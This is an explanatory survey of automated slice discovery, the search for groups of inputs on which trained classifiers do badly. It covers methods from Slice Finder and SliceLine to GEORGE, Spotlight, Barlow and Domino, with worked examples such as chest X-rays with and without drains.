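# Automated slice discovery: finding and describing where trained models fail

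## What a slice is and what it takes to describe one

Slice discovery is the automated search for groups of inputs on which a trained machine learning model does badly. An image classifier may be right nine times out of ten overall and still fail on most photographs from one country, or on most patients with one form of a disease. Testers usually miss such failures because a test yields one score for the whole data set and few data sets have labels for every group that might matter. Slice discovery methods don't need a list of groups to start from, and many of the newer ones also describe each group in words.

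The field's standard example is a chest X-ray classifier. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) examined a neural network trained on CXR-14, a public collection of 112,120 X-rays, to recognise fourteen conditions, including pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. A radiologist reviewed the network's mistakes and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. The radiologist then labelled the test images for drains, and the team scored the two groups separately by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive image above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). The network had an AUC of 0.87 on collapsed lungs overall, 0.94 on those with a drain and 0.77 on those without.

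This is clinically backwards, because an untreated collapsed lung can kill, while a patient with a drain has already been diagnosed and is being treated.

The overall score did not reveal the problem because 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had drains. If a group makes up a share *p* of the data and the model's accuracy on it is *g* points lower than on the rest, the group lowers overall accuracy by only *p* × *g* points. A group that is 5% of the data and 30 points worse lowers the average by 1.5 points. A fresh test set from the same hospitals would not reveal the problem either, because it would have the same mix of patients. The score changes when the mix does. *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation* reports that CheXNet, the classifier that the network in the 2020 study reproduced, did poorly on collapsed lungs without tubes and notably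 better as the share of cases with tubes increased.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues called this hidden stratification, meaning that the data contain unrecognised subsets that affect how well the model works. They cautioned that part of the gap they measured may come from harder images rather than reliance on the tube, because small untreated collapsed lungs are subtle enough that radiologists commonly miss them.

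*Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models* (Li, Dapamede and colleagues, 2025) compared small collapsed lungs that had a chest tube in the image with small ones that did not. The study added a simple classifier to each of eight large pretrained image models and looked only at the smallest quarter of cases. The best two models detected about 96% of the cases with a tube. On those without one, all eight did no better than guessing, and the best reached 72% after further training of the whole model. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues, 2025) found that five of six models did better on images with chest tubes.

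The gap is not universal, though. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, measured AUCs of 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. Oakden-Rayner, Jones and colleagues, in *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?*, tested a network with much broader training and concluded that it "can be resilient" on several subgroups of collapsed lung. The failure therefore depends on the particular model and its training data, so each model has to be checked for it.

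### Definitions

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *DOMINO*, define a slice as a group of examples that share an attribute or characteristic. X-rays without a chest drain are a slice, whether or not any model has trouble with them. An error slice is a slice on which a given model does markedly worse. Written as a condition:

accuracy on the slice < accuracy on everything else − ε

The choice of margin ε depends on the application; in their experiments it was 10 percentage points. Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022) define a "blindspot" very similarly in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*.

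Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, compare the group with the whole data set instead of the remainder, and call the difference the performance gap. The choice of comparison can decide whether a group counts as a slice. Singla, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction*, studied a classifier that got 31% of purse images wrong, and 42% of those in which a feature resembling a buckle was weak or absent. That is a gap of 11 points against all purses. The published rates imply that these images make up about 47% of the class, so the error rate on the other purses is only 21%, and the gap against those is 21 points. If a slice needed a gap of at least 20 points, this group would qualify only when compared with the other purses. The gap against the whole equals the gap against the rest multiplied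 by (1 − *p*), where *p* is the group's share of the data, so the two are nearly equal for small groups and differ more for large ones.

A slice discovery method takes a trained model and labelled data, normally data held back from training, and returns candidate error slices. The data must be labelled with the right answers, but most methods for images do not need labels for attributes such as drains. This is their main advantage, because developers may not have records of the attributes that matter. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that in medical imaging, the clinically important failures do not always match the records developers have.

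### Where error slices come from

Eyuboglu and colleagues surveyed published failures and sorted them into three kinds.

Some slices are rare in the training data, so a model can do badly on them with little effect on its overall performance. The survey gives the example of speech recognisers that did worse for African American speakers. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues produced the effect on purpose with CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in which each broad class contains five narrower ones. When they removed three quarters of the dolphin photographs from the training data, accuracy on dolphins fell by 14 points, while accuracy on the broad class that includes them fell by 4.

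The errors in the chest-drain case come from a spurious correlation. The drain occurs with the disease but isn't part of it, and the model learns to use it. As a result, the model tends to miss collapsed lungs without drains and raise false alarms on healthy lungs with them. Melanoma detectors have failed in a similar way, because dermatologists draw on suspicious moles with a surgical marker before photographing them.

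The remaining kind of slice comes from wrong labels. Annotators may disagree on whether a hot dog is a sandwich, or an automatic labelling rule may fail on images from one brand of scanner. A model that learns from those labels will do badly on such examples.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues would add a fourth cause, features that are hard to see. Their hip-fracture model found 98.1% of fractures overall but 90.0% of the subtle ones. Models also don't always do worse on rare cases. In a set of limb X-rays, implanted metal made up only 11% of the abnormal cases, yet a model did better on it (AUC 0.98) than on abnormalities in general (0.91), presumably because metal is bright on an X-ray.

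### Why the words matter

Misclassified images are not much use until someone can say what they have in common. Johnson and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car company that learns its detector misses stop signs in snow. The company can collect more snowy footage or delay the launch in regions where it snows. Stanford AI Lab's *Discovering systematic errors with cross-modal embeddings* points out that a diagnostic model that does worse on younger patients probably should not be used in a children's hospital. Developers can also warn a model's users. A radiologist who knows about the drains will put less trust in a negative result for an untreated patient.

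All of these take effort, which is wasted if the description is wrong. If the detector already works well in snow, retraining it on extra snow data may even make it worse on other groups.

The returned set is the group of examples that a method returns. The description is the wording that a person or a machine attaches to that set. The described population is every input that fits the wording, including inputs the method never returned. Any of these three can be sound when another is not, as the chest drain example shows.

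A useful set of images can still be given the wrong description. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also ran a simple clustering algorithm on the collapsed-lung images. Drains appeared in 17% of the images in the high-error cluster and 84% of those in the low-error cluster. The high-error cluster is a useful set, but it has no caption, and someone could easily caption it by the patients' sex, because drains are not equally common in men and women. Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024) studied this confusion in *Slicing Through Bias*. Earlier researchers had found that collapsed-lung classifiers performed differently for men and women, even after training on equal numbers of each. Olesen and colleagues also found a significant difference on the CheXpert dataset, but it was no longer significant once they equalised the share of drains between the sexes in the test set.

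A description can also be accurate when some examples in the set don't match it. "Collapsed lungs without a chest drain" correctly described where the 2020 network failed, although about one in six images in the high-error cluster showed a drain.

The most misleading case is a set and a description that match each other perfectly but are wrong about the population. Suppose a better classifier catches 95% of collapsed lungs without drains. A method that searches for errors may return only the 5% it misses. Every image in that set fits "no chest drain" and the model's accuracy on the set is zero, so the obvious conclusion is that the model fails on collapsed lungs without drains, which is false. Plumb and colleagues make the same argument with a model that recognises 90% of "zebras with people".

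Checking the population is hard because someone must first find its members. Pedersen and colleagues inspected five images closely and found a visible drain in three that another model had labeled "no drain". Estimates of how many collapsed-lung cases in CXR-14 have drains also differ. Oakden-Rayner found drains in 80% of those cases in the test set, while the share was below half according to the labels that Olesen and colleagues used for a random sample from the same collection.

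### What a useful result has to pass

For a group to count as a slice, the model must do worse on it by the chosen margin. The group must also be coherent, meaning that its members share one concept that a person would recognise. A random handful of the model's mistakes meets the first requirement, because the model's accuracy on it is zero, but it isn't coherent. Coherence is hard to measure. In *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025) observed that existing evaluations needed slices labelled in advance, and proposed a geometric measure as a substitute.

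Next, the description must be neither too broad nor too narrow for the group. If a model fails on all zebras, "zebras with people" is true but would lead its owners to collect the wrong data. Finally, the description has to generalise, meaning that the model also does markedly worse on new inputs that match it. A description can meet the earlier requirements and still fail this one. Johnson and colleagues found no significant link between how many images in a slice matched a person's description and whether that description was correct. Eyuboglu and colleagues decide whether a slice has been found by checking which examples the method grouped together, not the wording of the description.

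Coverage is the share of all the model's errors that fall inside the described groups. A list of good descriptions might account for only a small share of those errors. In the study by Singla and colleagues, the buckle-less purses held 64% of the errors on purses, but also nearly half the images. Raising coverage usually lowers severity. At the extreme, the whole data set covers every error but is uninformative as a group. Singla and colleagues rank groups by multiplying error rate by coverage. That works for comparing the parts of one split, but it can favor a whole class over a more specific group within it, as when the purse class scores 0.31 and the buckle-less group only 0.27. *PRIME* (2023) argues that evaluations of these methods should include coverage, but concentrates on other measures itself.

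Full coverage may be impossible. Drains are visible, but Olesen and colleagues warn that other troublesome features may not be. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points to failures that stem from properties of the image signal that no clinical record mentions, and people may have no word for a group defined by such properties.

### Embeddings, CLIP and clustering

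Grouping images by content requires a way to measure how similar they are. Comparing pixels works badly, so most methods compare embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that a neural network computes for each input so that similar inputs get similar lists. It may come from the model under test, usually from its second-to-last layer, or from a separate model. The choice matters because training tends to make a classifier discard information that does not help with its task, and that information may be what the failures have in common.

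CLIP is a separate model of this sort that handles both pictures and text. It learned from a large number of captioned images, and its training pulled each image towards its own caption on the map and pushed it away from the others, so a phrase can be compared directly with a picture. Sourget and colleagues diagnose X-rays by measuring how close an image lies to the phrase "Chest" plus the name of a disease and how close it lies to "Chest No Findings", then turning the two similarities into a probability. The same method can describe a group of images by finding the phrase nearest to them. However, as Li and colleagues explain, when the captions are vague or incomplete, a model trained to match them may lose visual detail that the text never mentions.

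Clustering divides the points on the map into groups that lie close together. The simplest version, k-means, starts with a chosen number of centres, assigns every point to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its points, and repeats until little changes. Every image ends up in exactly one cluster. A mixture model is more flexible because it treats the data as several overlapping clouds, each with its own centre, spread and share of the points. It estimates the probability that an image belongs to each cloud, so an image near a border might have a 60% probability of belonging to one and a 40% probability of belonging to another.

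Neither algorithm uses the model's errors by default. Either may group X-rays by body size or by scanner, and the model may do equally well on every cluster. A slice discovery method must therefore either rank the finished clusters by error rate or include the model's errors in the input to the clustering.

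## First methods, 2018 to 2021: searching attributes and clustering errors

The easiest data to search is a table with named columns, such as loan records or a census. Each candidate slice is a filter on those columns, for example "country is Germany and age is 20 to 30", which also serves as the slice's description. The filter selects every matching row, including those the model got right, so a method can't mislead anyone by returning only the failures from a group that the model mostly handles well. But a table allows far more filters than anyone could check by hand.

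### Slice Finder

Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018) describe Slice Finder, a system for this search, in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*. Their main example is a classifier that predicts from US census records whether a person earns more than $50,000. They measured its mistakes by log loss, a penalty that grows as the model gives less probability to the right answer. The average loss was 0.35 for everyone, 0.22 for women, 0.41 for men and 0.56 for the roughly 400 people with doctorates.

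Slice Finder begins by cutting numeric columns such as age into ranges. It then takes every slice with a single condition and computes an effect size, which is the gap in average loss between the slice and the rest of the data, scaled by how much the losses vary:

effect size = √2 × (average loss on the slice − average loss on the rest) ÷ √(variance on the slice + variance on the rest)

An effect size of 1 means the two averages differ by one standard deviation. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Slice Finder tests the slices that reach the user's threshold for statistical significance, starting with the largest, and adds those that pass to the list. It then adds a second condition to the slices that failed either check, and continues this way until it has as many slices as the user requested. It never adds conditions to a slice already on the list, because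 the result would be smaller and harder to read.

Suppose a model has read 1,000 X-rays at a hospital and got 100 wrong, and the hospital's records give the type of scanner and the patient's age.

| Slice | X-rays | Errors | Error rate | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portable scanner | 200 | 40 | 20% | 0.37 |
| Aged 65 or over | 400 | 52 | 13% | 0.16 |
| Portable scanner and aged 65 or over | 80 | 28 | 35% | 0.70 |

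The model gets 20% of X-rays from portable scanners wrong, compared with 7.5% (60 of 800) of the others. If each loss is 0 or 1, the variance is the error rate times one minus the error rate, which is 0.160 for portable scanners and 0.069 for the others. The effect size is therefore 1.414 × 0.125 ÷ √0.229, or 0.37.

With a threshold of 0.3, Slice Finder would report portable scanners and never test the group in the last row of the table. That description is too broad, because younger patients on portable scanners have 12 errors in 120 X-rays, the same as the overall rate. With a threshold of 0.4, which Chung and colleagues used to compare methods, portable scanners fall just short of the threshold, so the search adds the age condition and reports the group with the 35% error rate.

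On the census data, the search ranked married people first (14,065 people, effect size 0.58). Chung and colleagues also tried k-means clustering on the same table. The clusters had an average effect size of around zero, and they were often hard to summarize because the people in them had so many different values in each column. To test the methods against a known answer, they chose slices at random and flipped half the labels in them. Slice Finder's search recovered these slices more accurately than clustering or a decision tree did. A decision tree divides the data into separate pieces, so it cannot return overlapping slices.

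### Slices that look bad by chance

Even a model that is equally accurate on every slice will show different error rates on different slices, because each slice is a limited sample. A significance test at the usual 5% level flags about one harmless slice in twenty. Chung and colleagues point out that after eight tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 34% (1 − 0.95⁸). A table with 15 columns of ten values each has 10,500 slices with two conditions, and testing them all would produce about 500 false alarms.

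Small slices cause most of the trouble. The effect size takes no account of how many examples a slice contains, so Slice Finder also uses Welch's t-test, which does:

t = (average loss on the slice − average loss on the rest) ÷ √(variance on the slice ÷ size of the slice + variance on the rest ÷ size of the rest)

For the portable scanners *t* is 4.2, a value that chance would produce less than once in 10,000 tests. Compare a slice that the decision tree found in the census data, which had an effect size of 1.07 but contained only five people. If losses vary about as much inside that slice as outside it, *t* is roughly 2.4, which chance alone would reach in about 4% of tests. The slice would pass a single test at the 5% level, but a search through thousands of slices would turn up many like it. (Chung and colleagues assumed for simplicity in that experiment that every slice was significant.)

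The best-known remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 10,000 tests, each slice would have to pass at the 0.0005% level, and many slices with real problems would fail. The correction also requires knowing the number of tests in advance, but that number is unknown if the search stops once it has found enough slices.

Slice Finder instead uses α-investing, which keeps the expected number of false discoveries below a set fraction of the expected number of discoveries, such as one in twenty. It treats the permitted error as a budget. Each test uses some of the budget, and each discovery adds some back. Slice Finder risks the whole budget on each test, so an early failure can leave little for later tests. It therefore tests the largest slices first, because they are the most likely to pass. A later attribute search, *AutoSlicer* (2022), combines a significance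 threshold with a minimum slice size.

### SliceLine

Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, objected that Slice Finder's refusal to look inside a reported slice may hide the worst ones, as happens in the hospital example at the lower threshold. They were also uneasy that a search with shortcuts cannot guarantee that it has found the worst slices. SliceLine gives every slice a single score and finds the highest-scoring ones exactly:

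score = α × (error rate on the slice ÷ overall error rate − 1) − (1 − α) × (number of rows ÷ size of the slice − 1)

The first part rewards a high error rate and the second penalises a small slice. The weight α (unrelated to the α in α-investing) sets the balance between them. The whole data set scores zero, and SliceLine returns only slices that score above zero and contain at least 32 rows or 1% of the data, whichever is larger.

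With α at 0.95, portable scanners score 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 4 = 0.75 and older patients score 0.21. Older patients on portable scanners score 0.95 × 2.5 − 0.05 × 11.5 = 1.80, so the group with the highest error rate ranks first. At α = 0.82, portable scanners rank above this narrower group, with a score of 0.10 against −0.02.

No slice can score above zero at 0.5, which Sagadeeva and Boehm describe as the balanced setting. This is because the ratio of error rates in the first part equals the slice's share of all errors multiplied by the ratio of sizes in the second part, and that share can't exceed 1. Most of their experiments used 0.95. At that setting, a slice must contain more than 5% of the model's errors to score above zero.

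The number of possible slices grows exponentially with the number of columns, so an exact search has to rule out most of them without evaluating them. SliceLine relies on the fact that adding a condition can only remove rows. If a slice is below the minimum size, so is every slice within it. The total number of errors can't rise either, which limits how high any narrower slice can score. Suppose 50 of the hospital's X-rays came from one brand of scanner and the model got six of them wrong. The best possible slice within that group would have all six errors among 32 X-rays and score −0.68, so SliceLine can skip every combination that includes the brand. Once the list is full, a slice also has to beat the lowest score on it.

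SliceLine works on very large tables. In a set of 192 million advertising records with 75.6 million distinct column values, only 209 values were common enough to meet the minimum slice size. SliceLine searched combinations of up to six conditions in under 45 minutes on a computer cluster. Apache SystemDS now includes it as a built-in function.

Sagadeeva and Boehm measured SliceLine's speed and pruning but did not test whether the slices it finds also have high error on new data. SliceLine has no significance test, but Sagadeeva and Boehm argue that false discoveries are unlikely because slices have a minimum size, the list is short and people inspect it. This argument is weaker for small tables. In the hospital example, a slice of 32 X-rays needs at least nine errors to score above zero. If the true error rate were 10% everywhere, about 3 in 1,000 slices of that size would reach nine errors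 by chance, so a search over 10,000 of them would find about 30. A real problem like the 35% group would still rank first, but if the model had no weak spots, every slice on the list would be there by chance. The argument is stronger for large tables such as the census data, which has 32,561 rows and a minimum slice size of 326 people.

### Grouping images without columns

Attribute searches are limited to attributes that someone has recorded. In the chest-drain example, a search over patients' sex and age might have found a gap between men and women but missed the drains. Researchers who worked with images therefore turned to embeddings.

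Kim, Ghorbani and Zou (2018), in *Multiaccuracy*, trained a second, much simpler model to predict the mistakes of the first. Their test case was a network that classifies faces as male or female. They took the embedding from an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and then rebuilds the image from the code. A linear formula, which they call the auditor, learned to predict from the code how far the classifier would be wrong and in which direction. The aim is a classifier that meets the following condition for every function *c* in some family of simple tests:

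average of *c*(x) × (*f*(x) − *y*(x)) ≤ α

Here *f*(x) is the prediction for image x, *y*(x) is the right answer and α is a small tolerance. If *c* is 1 for images in a group and 0 for all others, the condition limits how much the predictions for that group can be too high. When the auditor finds a violation, the method adjusts the predictions and runs the audit again. It returns a score for every image and a corrected classifier, but no list of groups.

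The choice of embedding seemed to matter, but the differences were small. Kim and colleagues tested the classifier on a balanced set of faces from an earlier audit of commercial systems, and it misclassified 39.8% of the darker-skinned women. Correcting it with the autoencoder's codes reduced this to 12.5%, although the auditor had no labels for skin colour. With embeddings from the classifier's last two layers, the error rates were 13.6% and 17.0%. Kim and colleagues suggest that these layers contain less information about features such as skin colour. The test included only about 88 darker-skinned women, so these two results differ from the autoencoder's by one person and four people.

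Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020), in *No Subclass Left Behind*, used the classifier's own embedding. They reasoned that a classifier's answer depends only on its final layer of features, so it must do equally well on two kinds of image that are distributed identically in that layer. A gap in accuracy therefore implies that the two kinds are at least partly separate there, and clustering may be able to find them.

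GEORGE compresses the embedding to very few dimensions and clusters the images of each class separately. In early trials, k-means and mixture models often missed small clusters, where the classifier tends to do badly. GEORGE therefore splits the data more finely than usual and discards splits that look spurious. It gives every image a cluster number, then trains a new classifier, concentrating on whichever cluster has the highest loss.

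GEORGE does its clustering mostly without regard to errors. d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021), in *The Spotlight*, made the errors part of the search. They also took the embedding from the model's final hidden layer, but looked for one region at a time. Each example gets a weight that falls with its distance from a centre:

weight = max(1 − τ × distance², 0)

Spotlight adjusts the centre and the sharpness τ to make the weighted average loss as high as possible. The weights must total at least a set minimum, which keeps the region from shrinking to the single example with the highest loss. After finding one region, Spotlight reduces the losses of the examples in it and searches again. It returns the examples in each region, ranked by weight. Unlike GEORGE's clusters, a region can include examples from several classes. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, one region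 contained many sorts of tools that the model had trouble telling apart.

Singla and colleagues found the purse example with Barlow, a method that returns to filters but makes its own columns. These columns are the features of a separate network trained to withstand small deliberate changes to its input, which makes pictures of its features easier for people to interpret. For one class at a time, Barlow selects the 20 features that give the most information about whether the classifier fails, then fits a decision tree at most three questions deep. A path through the tree defines the slice. For purses, the path was "feature 1456 is below 0.3641". To interpret feature 1456, a person looks at the images with the highest values for it, heatmaps of the relevant regions, and copies of the images that Barlow has altered to raise the feature further. The researchers interpreted the feature as "buckle"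 from those pictures.

### What counted as success

Some of the evidence showed only that the groups had high error rates. D'Eon and colleagues found that Spotlight's first region had a higher average loss than any cluster from an ordinary mixture model on three of four data sets. Since Spotlight maximises loss, this shows that the optimisation works but doesn't show that the examples have anything in common. Singla and colleagues scored each decision tree by multiplying error rate by coverage for each final group and adding up the results, and they reported that deeper trees scored better. But splitting a group can never lower this score, even if the split is random. Singla and colleagues also selected features and cut-offs from about 2,000 candidates without a correction like Slice Finder's.

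Comparing the clusters with known subgroups is a harder test. Sohoni and colleagues used a set of celebrity photographs in which only 6% of the blond people are men. A standard classifier for blond hair recognised just 40.3% of those men. In every run, GEORGE produced a cluster that contained at least 88% of the blond men, but men could make up as little as 14% of it. GEORGE partly succeeded in measuring the problem, since accuracy on the worst cluster was 56.7%, much closer to the true 40.3% than the overall accuracy of 95.7% was. But the cluster was nearly useless for describing the problem, because someone who looked at ten of its images might see only one or two men. When Sohoni and colleagues replaced the classifier's embedding with one from a large pretrained model, the share of men rose to at least 93%, although the cluster then contained only about two thirds of the blond men. On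 the other data sets, GEORGE worked better with the classifier's own embedding.

Testing a method on known subgroups shows whether it finds problems that somebody has already labelled, but not how many of its other groups are false or how many real slices it missed. For this reason, Plumb and colleagues later tested Spotlight and Barlow on planted slices.

When groups had no labels, researchers mostly looked at the images. After the first round of auditing, Kim and colleagues noted that the three highest-scoring faces were all women and the lowest-scoring were men in suits. After the second round, the highest-scoring faces were all darker-skinned women. D'Eon and colleagues described the regions they found in a set of face photographs as side views, young children and faces in shadow. They preferred these to GEORGE's clusters, whose images seemed to "share little in common beyond their labels".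 They also chose the region size by eye, rejecting smaller regions that showed no common theme and larger ones that included too much.

Spotlight's best case is a classifier of Amazon reviews. The reviews with the highest losses were almost all mislabelled, for example complaints with four or five stars. Spotlight instead found a group of reviews written in Spanish, which the model consistently rated negative because it had trained only on English. This description is convincing even without a further test, because it fits the group and the English-only training is an obvious cause of the errors.

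Singla and colleagues also asked other people to name the features. Crowd workers found about two thirds of 1,200 feature visualisations reasonably easy to describe. Fourteen machine learning practitioners at Microsoft each examined two classes, the first chosen because its features were easy to describe. All of them could describe the features of at least one class, but four could do so for only one, in some cases because a feature mixed two things, such as sky and wires.

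None of this tests whether the descriptions are accurate. Johnson and colleagues observe that most such evaluations, and the study with practitioners, never checked whether the model does worse on the group described. In the purse example, the 42% error rate is for images with a low value of feature 1456. Singla and colleagues saw no buckles in a random sample of the failures among these images, but they did not compare the error rates for purses with and without buckles. If many purses without buckles have a high value of the feature, the error rate for all purses without buckles could be quite different.

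An attribute search defines a group with a filter that can be reused on new data. If a hospital learns that its model does poorly on portable-scanner X-rays of older patients, it can run the same filter on next month's X-rays and count the errors. With a cluster, the hospital can check whether new images that fall in the same region also have a high error rate, but to test the name given to the cluster, someone has to find images that match it.

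Naming a region may also take knowledge that the researchers lack. In a set of 6,000 chest X-rays, d'Eon and colleagues recognised the pattern in two regions, one of images with a letter "R" at the side and one of images with very high contrast. Both patterns were also easy to see in a plain list of the worst mistakes. The other regions may have had medically meaningful patterns, but nobody on the team had the radiology training to see them. They warn that Spotlight can reveal a systematic error but can't prove that a model has none.

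Sohoni and colleagues had more success with skin lesions because their data recorded which lesions had needed a biopsy. Nearly half of the harmless lesions had a brightly coloured patch in their images, which made them easy to classify. In 70% of runs, GEORGE also divided the harmless lesions without a patch into separate clusters. In one of these, at least 77% of the images showed lesions that had needed a biopsy, against fewer than 7% in every other cluster. GEORGE formed this cluster without the biopsy records, and the researchers then used the records to identify it. The classifier's AUC was 0.957 overall and 0.875 for the lesions that had needed a biopsy.

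Later researchers tried to get readable filters for data without columns by generating the columns automatically. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025) describes how SliceLine can search image attributes such as gender and how much of a person is hidden from view. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) uses language models to label data by any criterion a user writes down.

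## Clusters with captions: Domino and its contemporaries, 2022 to 2023

People had to name the clusters that GEORGE and Spotlight returned, and sometimes they could not. CLIP made it possible to automate this step, because a program can use it to find the phrase nearest to a cluster. Eyuboglu and colleagues built Domino on this idea in 2022 and presented it as the first slice discovery method to describe its slices in ordinary language. Within about a year, other researchers had found different ways to describe a model's errors in words.

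### How Domino works

Domino needs a labelled validation set and the classifier's predictions on it. It doesn't use the classifier's internals, so it also works on models that users can only query.

Domino first computes an embedding of every input. CLIP works for ordinary photographs but is likely to represent X-rays poorly. Eyuboglu and colleagues therefore trained similar models on chest X-rays paired with radiologists' reports, and on EEGs (recordings of the brain's electrical activity) paired with neurologists' reports. The EEG model had only 6,254 recordings to learn from, compared with CLIP's 400 million captioned images.

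Domino then fits a mixture model. Besides the usual centre, spread and share of the data, it estimates the proportion of each true label in a cluster and the proportion of each prediction. It looks for the clusters that maximise this log-likelihood:

ℓ = Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(Sⱼ) × P(zᵢ | Sⱼ) × P(yᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ × P(ŷᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ

Here zᵢ is the embedding of example i, yᵢ is its label, ŷᵢ is the classifier's prediction and Sⱼ is cluster j. The inner sum measures how well the clusters together account for one example, and the outer sum adds the results for all examples. The fitting procedure alternates between estimating how likely each example is to belong to each cluster and recalculating every cluster's centre, spread and proportions from those estimates.

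The weight γ sets how much the labels and predictions affect the clustering. At γ = 0 both terms equal 1, so Domino groups images by content alone. When γ is large, it groups them mainly by type of error.

Suppose an X-ray shows a collapsed lung that the classifier missed, and two clusters of equal size contain only X-rays of collapsed lungs. The classifier misses 10% of those in cluster A and 80% of those in cluster B. The X-ray's content is much more like cluster A's, so the embedding term is 1,000 times larger for A. At γ = 0, the odds are 1,000 to 1 that the X-ray belongs to A. At γ = 1, they fall to 125 to 1. At γ = 10, the prediction term favours B by a factor of 8¹⁰, or about a billion, so the odds are about a million to one that the X-ray belongs to B.

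Eyuboglu and colleagues used γ = 10 in their experiments. They advise users to lower it when the slices look incoherent and to raise it when the model does not underperform on them. They also considered a simpler design, which appends each example's loss to its embedding and runs ordinary clustering. It often failed to find the error slices, probably because the loss had too little influence beside the hundreds of other numbers in the embedding.

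Spotlight also searches by loss, which can be equally high for a missed disease and a false alarm. Domino treats the label and the prediction as separate quantities, so its clusters tend to contain one type of error. It fits 25 clusters and ranks them by how far the proportions of labels and predictions differ. If 90% of the X-rays in a cluster show a collapsed lung and the classifier reports one in only 30%, the cluster ranks high. Separating the error types matters because a cluster split evenly between missed collapsed lungs and false alarms would score zero, even though the classifier got every image wrong. Half the labels and half the predictions would be positive, so the proportions would match.

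To describe a slice, Domino averages the embeddings of the slice's members and subtracts the average embedding of their most common class. It then takes the dot product of the result with the embedding of each phrase in a large collection and returns the phrase with the highest score.

The subtraction removes what the slice shares with the rest of its class. In a simplified example, each embedding has only two numbers, one for how much an image resembles a car and one for how much it resembles an indoor scene. The average for all cars is (0.9, 0.1), and the average for a slice of photographs taken inside cars is (0.9, 0.6). Without the subtraction, the phrase "a photo of a car", at (1, 0), scores 0.90, higher than "a photo of a seat", at (0.2, 0.98), which scores 0.77. After the subtraction, the slice is at (0, 0.5), so the car phrase scores 0 and the seat phrase scores 0.49.

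The source of the phrases depends on the data. For celebrity portraits, Eyuboglu and colleagues wrote roughly thirty templates such as "a photo of a ___ woman", had a language model fill in the blanks, and kept the 10,000 most natural results. For ImageNet, they put "a photo of" before each of the 10,000 most frequent words in English Wikipedia. For the medical data, they used the text of doctors' reports.

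In *An Introduction to Slice Discovery with Domino*, Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues demonstrate the method on ResNet18, a widely used image classifier, acting as a car detector. It made 155 mistakes on 50,000 photographs, some of which were cars labelled as something else in ImageNet. Domino returned slices of car interiors, cars driving off road, vintage trucks, racing cars and police vehicles, as well as one slice whose photographs seemed to have nothing in common. Stanford AI Lab notes that a broadcaster of motor racing would care about errors on racing cars, while a self-driving car company might not mind errors on interiors. The researchers confirmed the descriptions by looking through the photographs in each slice, but did not measure how the detector performed on car interiors in general.

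### How often it found a planted slice

To measure how many slices Domino misses, Eyuboglu and colleagues created some deliberately. In one case they selected 30,000 celebrity photographs so that wearing glasses and wearing a necktie had a correlation of 0.8, then trained a classifier to detect neckties. The classifier was correct for 99.1% of the people without ties overall, but for only about half of those who wore glasses. They then ran Domino without giving it the labels for glasses. In one of the slices it returned, the ten most typical photographs all showed people with glasses and no tie.

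Precision-at-10 is the share of a discovered slice's ten most typical members that belong to the planted slice. The evaluation computes it for each planted slice, using the discovered slice that matches it best. A method loses no points for extra slices that match nothing, or for missing most of the planted slice, as long as those ten members are right.

Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 such settings, each with its own trained classifier: 984 with natural images, 221 with chest X-rays and 30 with EEGs. They planted all three kinds of slice from their survey. Rare slices made up 1% to 10% of their class in the training data. In correlation slices, a link between the label and another attribute did not hold, as in the glasses example. In noisy-label slices, 1% to 30% of the labels were wrong. They counted a setting only if the accuracy gap reached their 10-point margin.

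Domino found 36% of the slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. This figure may understate its performance, because a trained classifier can also have weaknesses that nobody planted, and Domino may have returned some of those instead. To remove this doubt, the researchers also simulated classifiers whose errors outside the planted slice were random. On natural images with simulated classifiers, the average precision-at-10 was 0.57 with CLIP embeddings, about 0.48 with embeddings from BiT, a network trained on images alone, and about 0.34 even with a network with random weights.

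With real trained classifiers on natural images, CLIP and BiT did equally well. Training on text therefore gave no advantage in grouping those photographs, although Domino still needs CLIP to describe the groups in words. CLIP and BiT both beat the classifier's own embedding, which GEORGE and Spotlight used, by nearly 15 points. The gap was much smaller for correlation slices, because a classifier that relies on glasses to detect neckties, for example, has to keep information about glasses in its embedding.

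Domino's clustering step helped most on rare and noisy-label slices. When every method received the same CLIP embeddings of natural images, Domino reached a precision-at-10 of 0.639 on these slices, about twice GEORGE's score, which was the next best.

A much simpler method did better than Domino on correlation slices. It divides the images into the cells of the confusion matrix, the table that counts examples by true label and prediction, and returns each cell as a slice. For the necktie detector, one cell would contain every person without a tie whom the detector labeled as wearing one. Most of these people probably wear glasses, so clustering can add little. The method also scored well on the correlation slices in X-rays and EEGs. Eyuboglu and colleagues concluded that inspecting the confusion matrix may be enough when a correlation is strong. Domino's more elaborate clustering was least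 useful on correlation slices, which account for 706 of the 1,235 settings (57%) in its evaluation.

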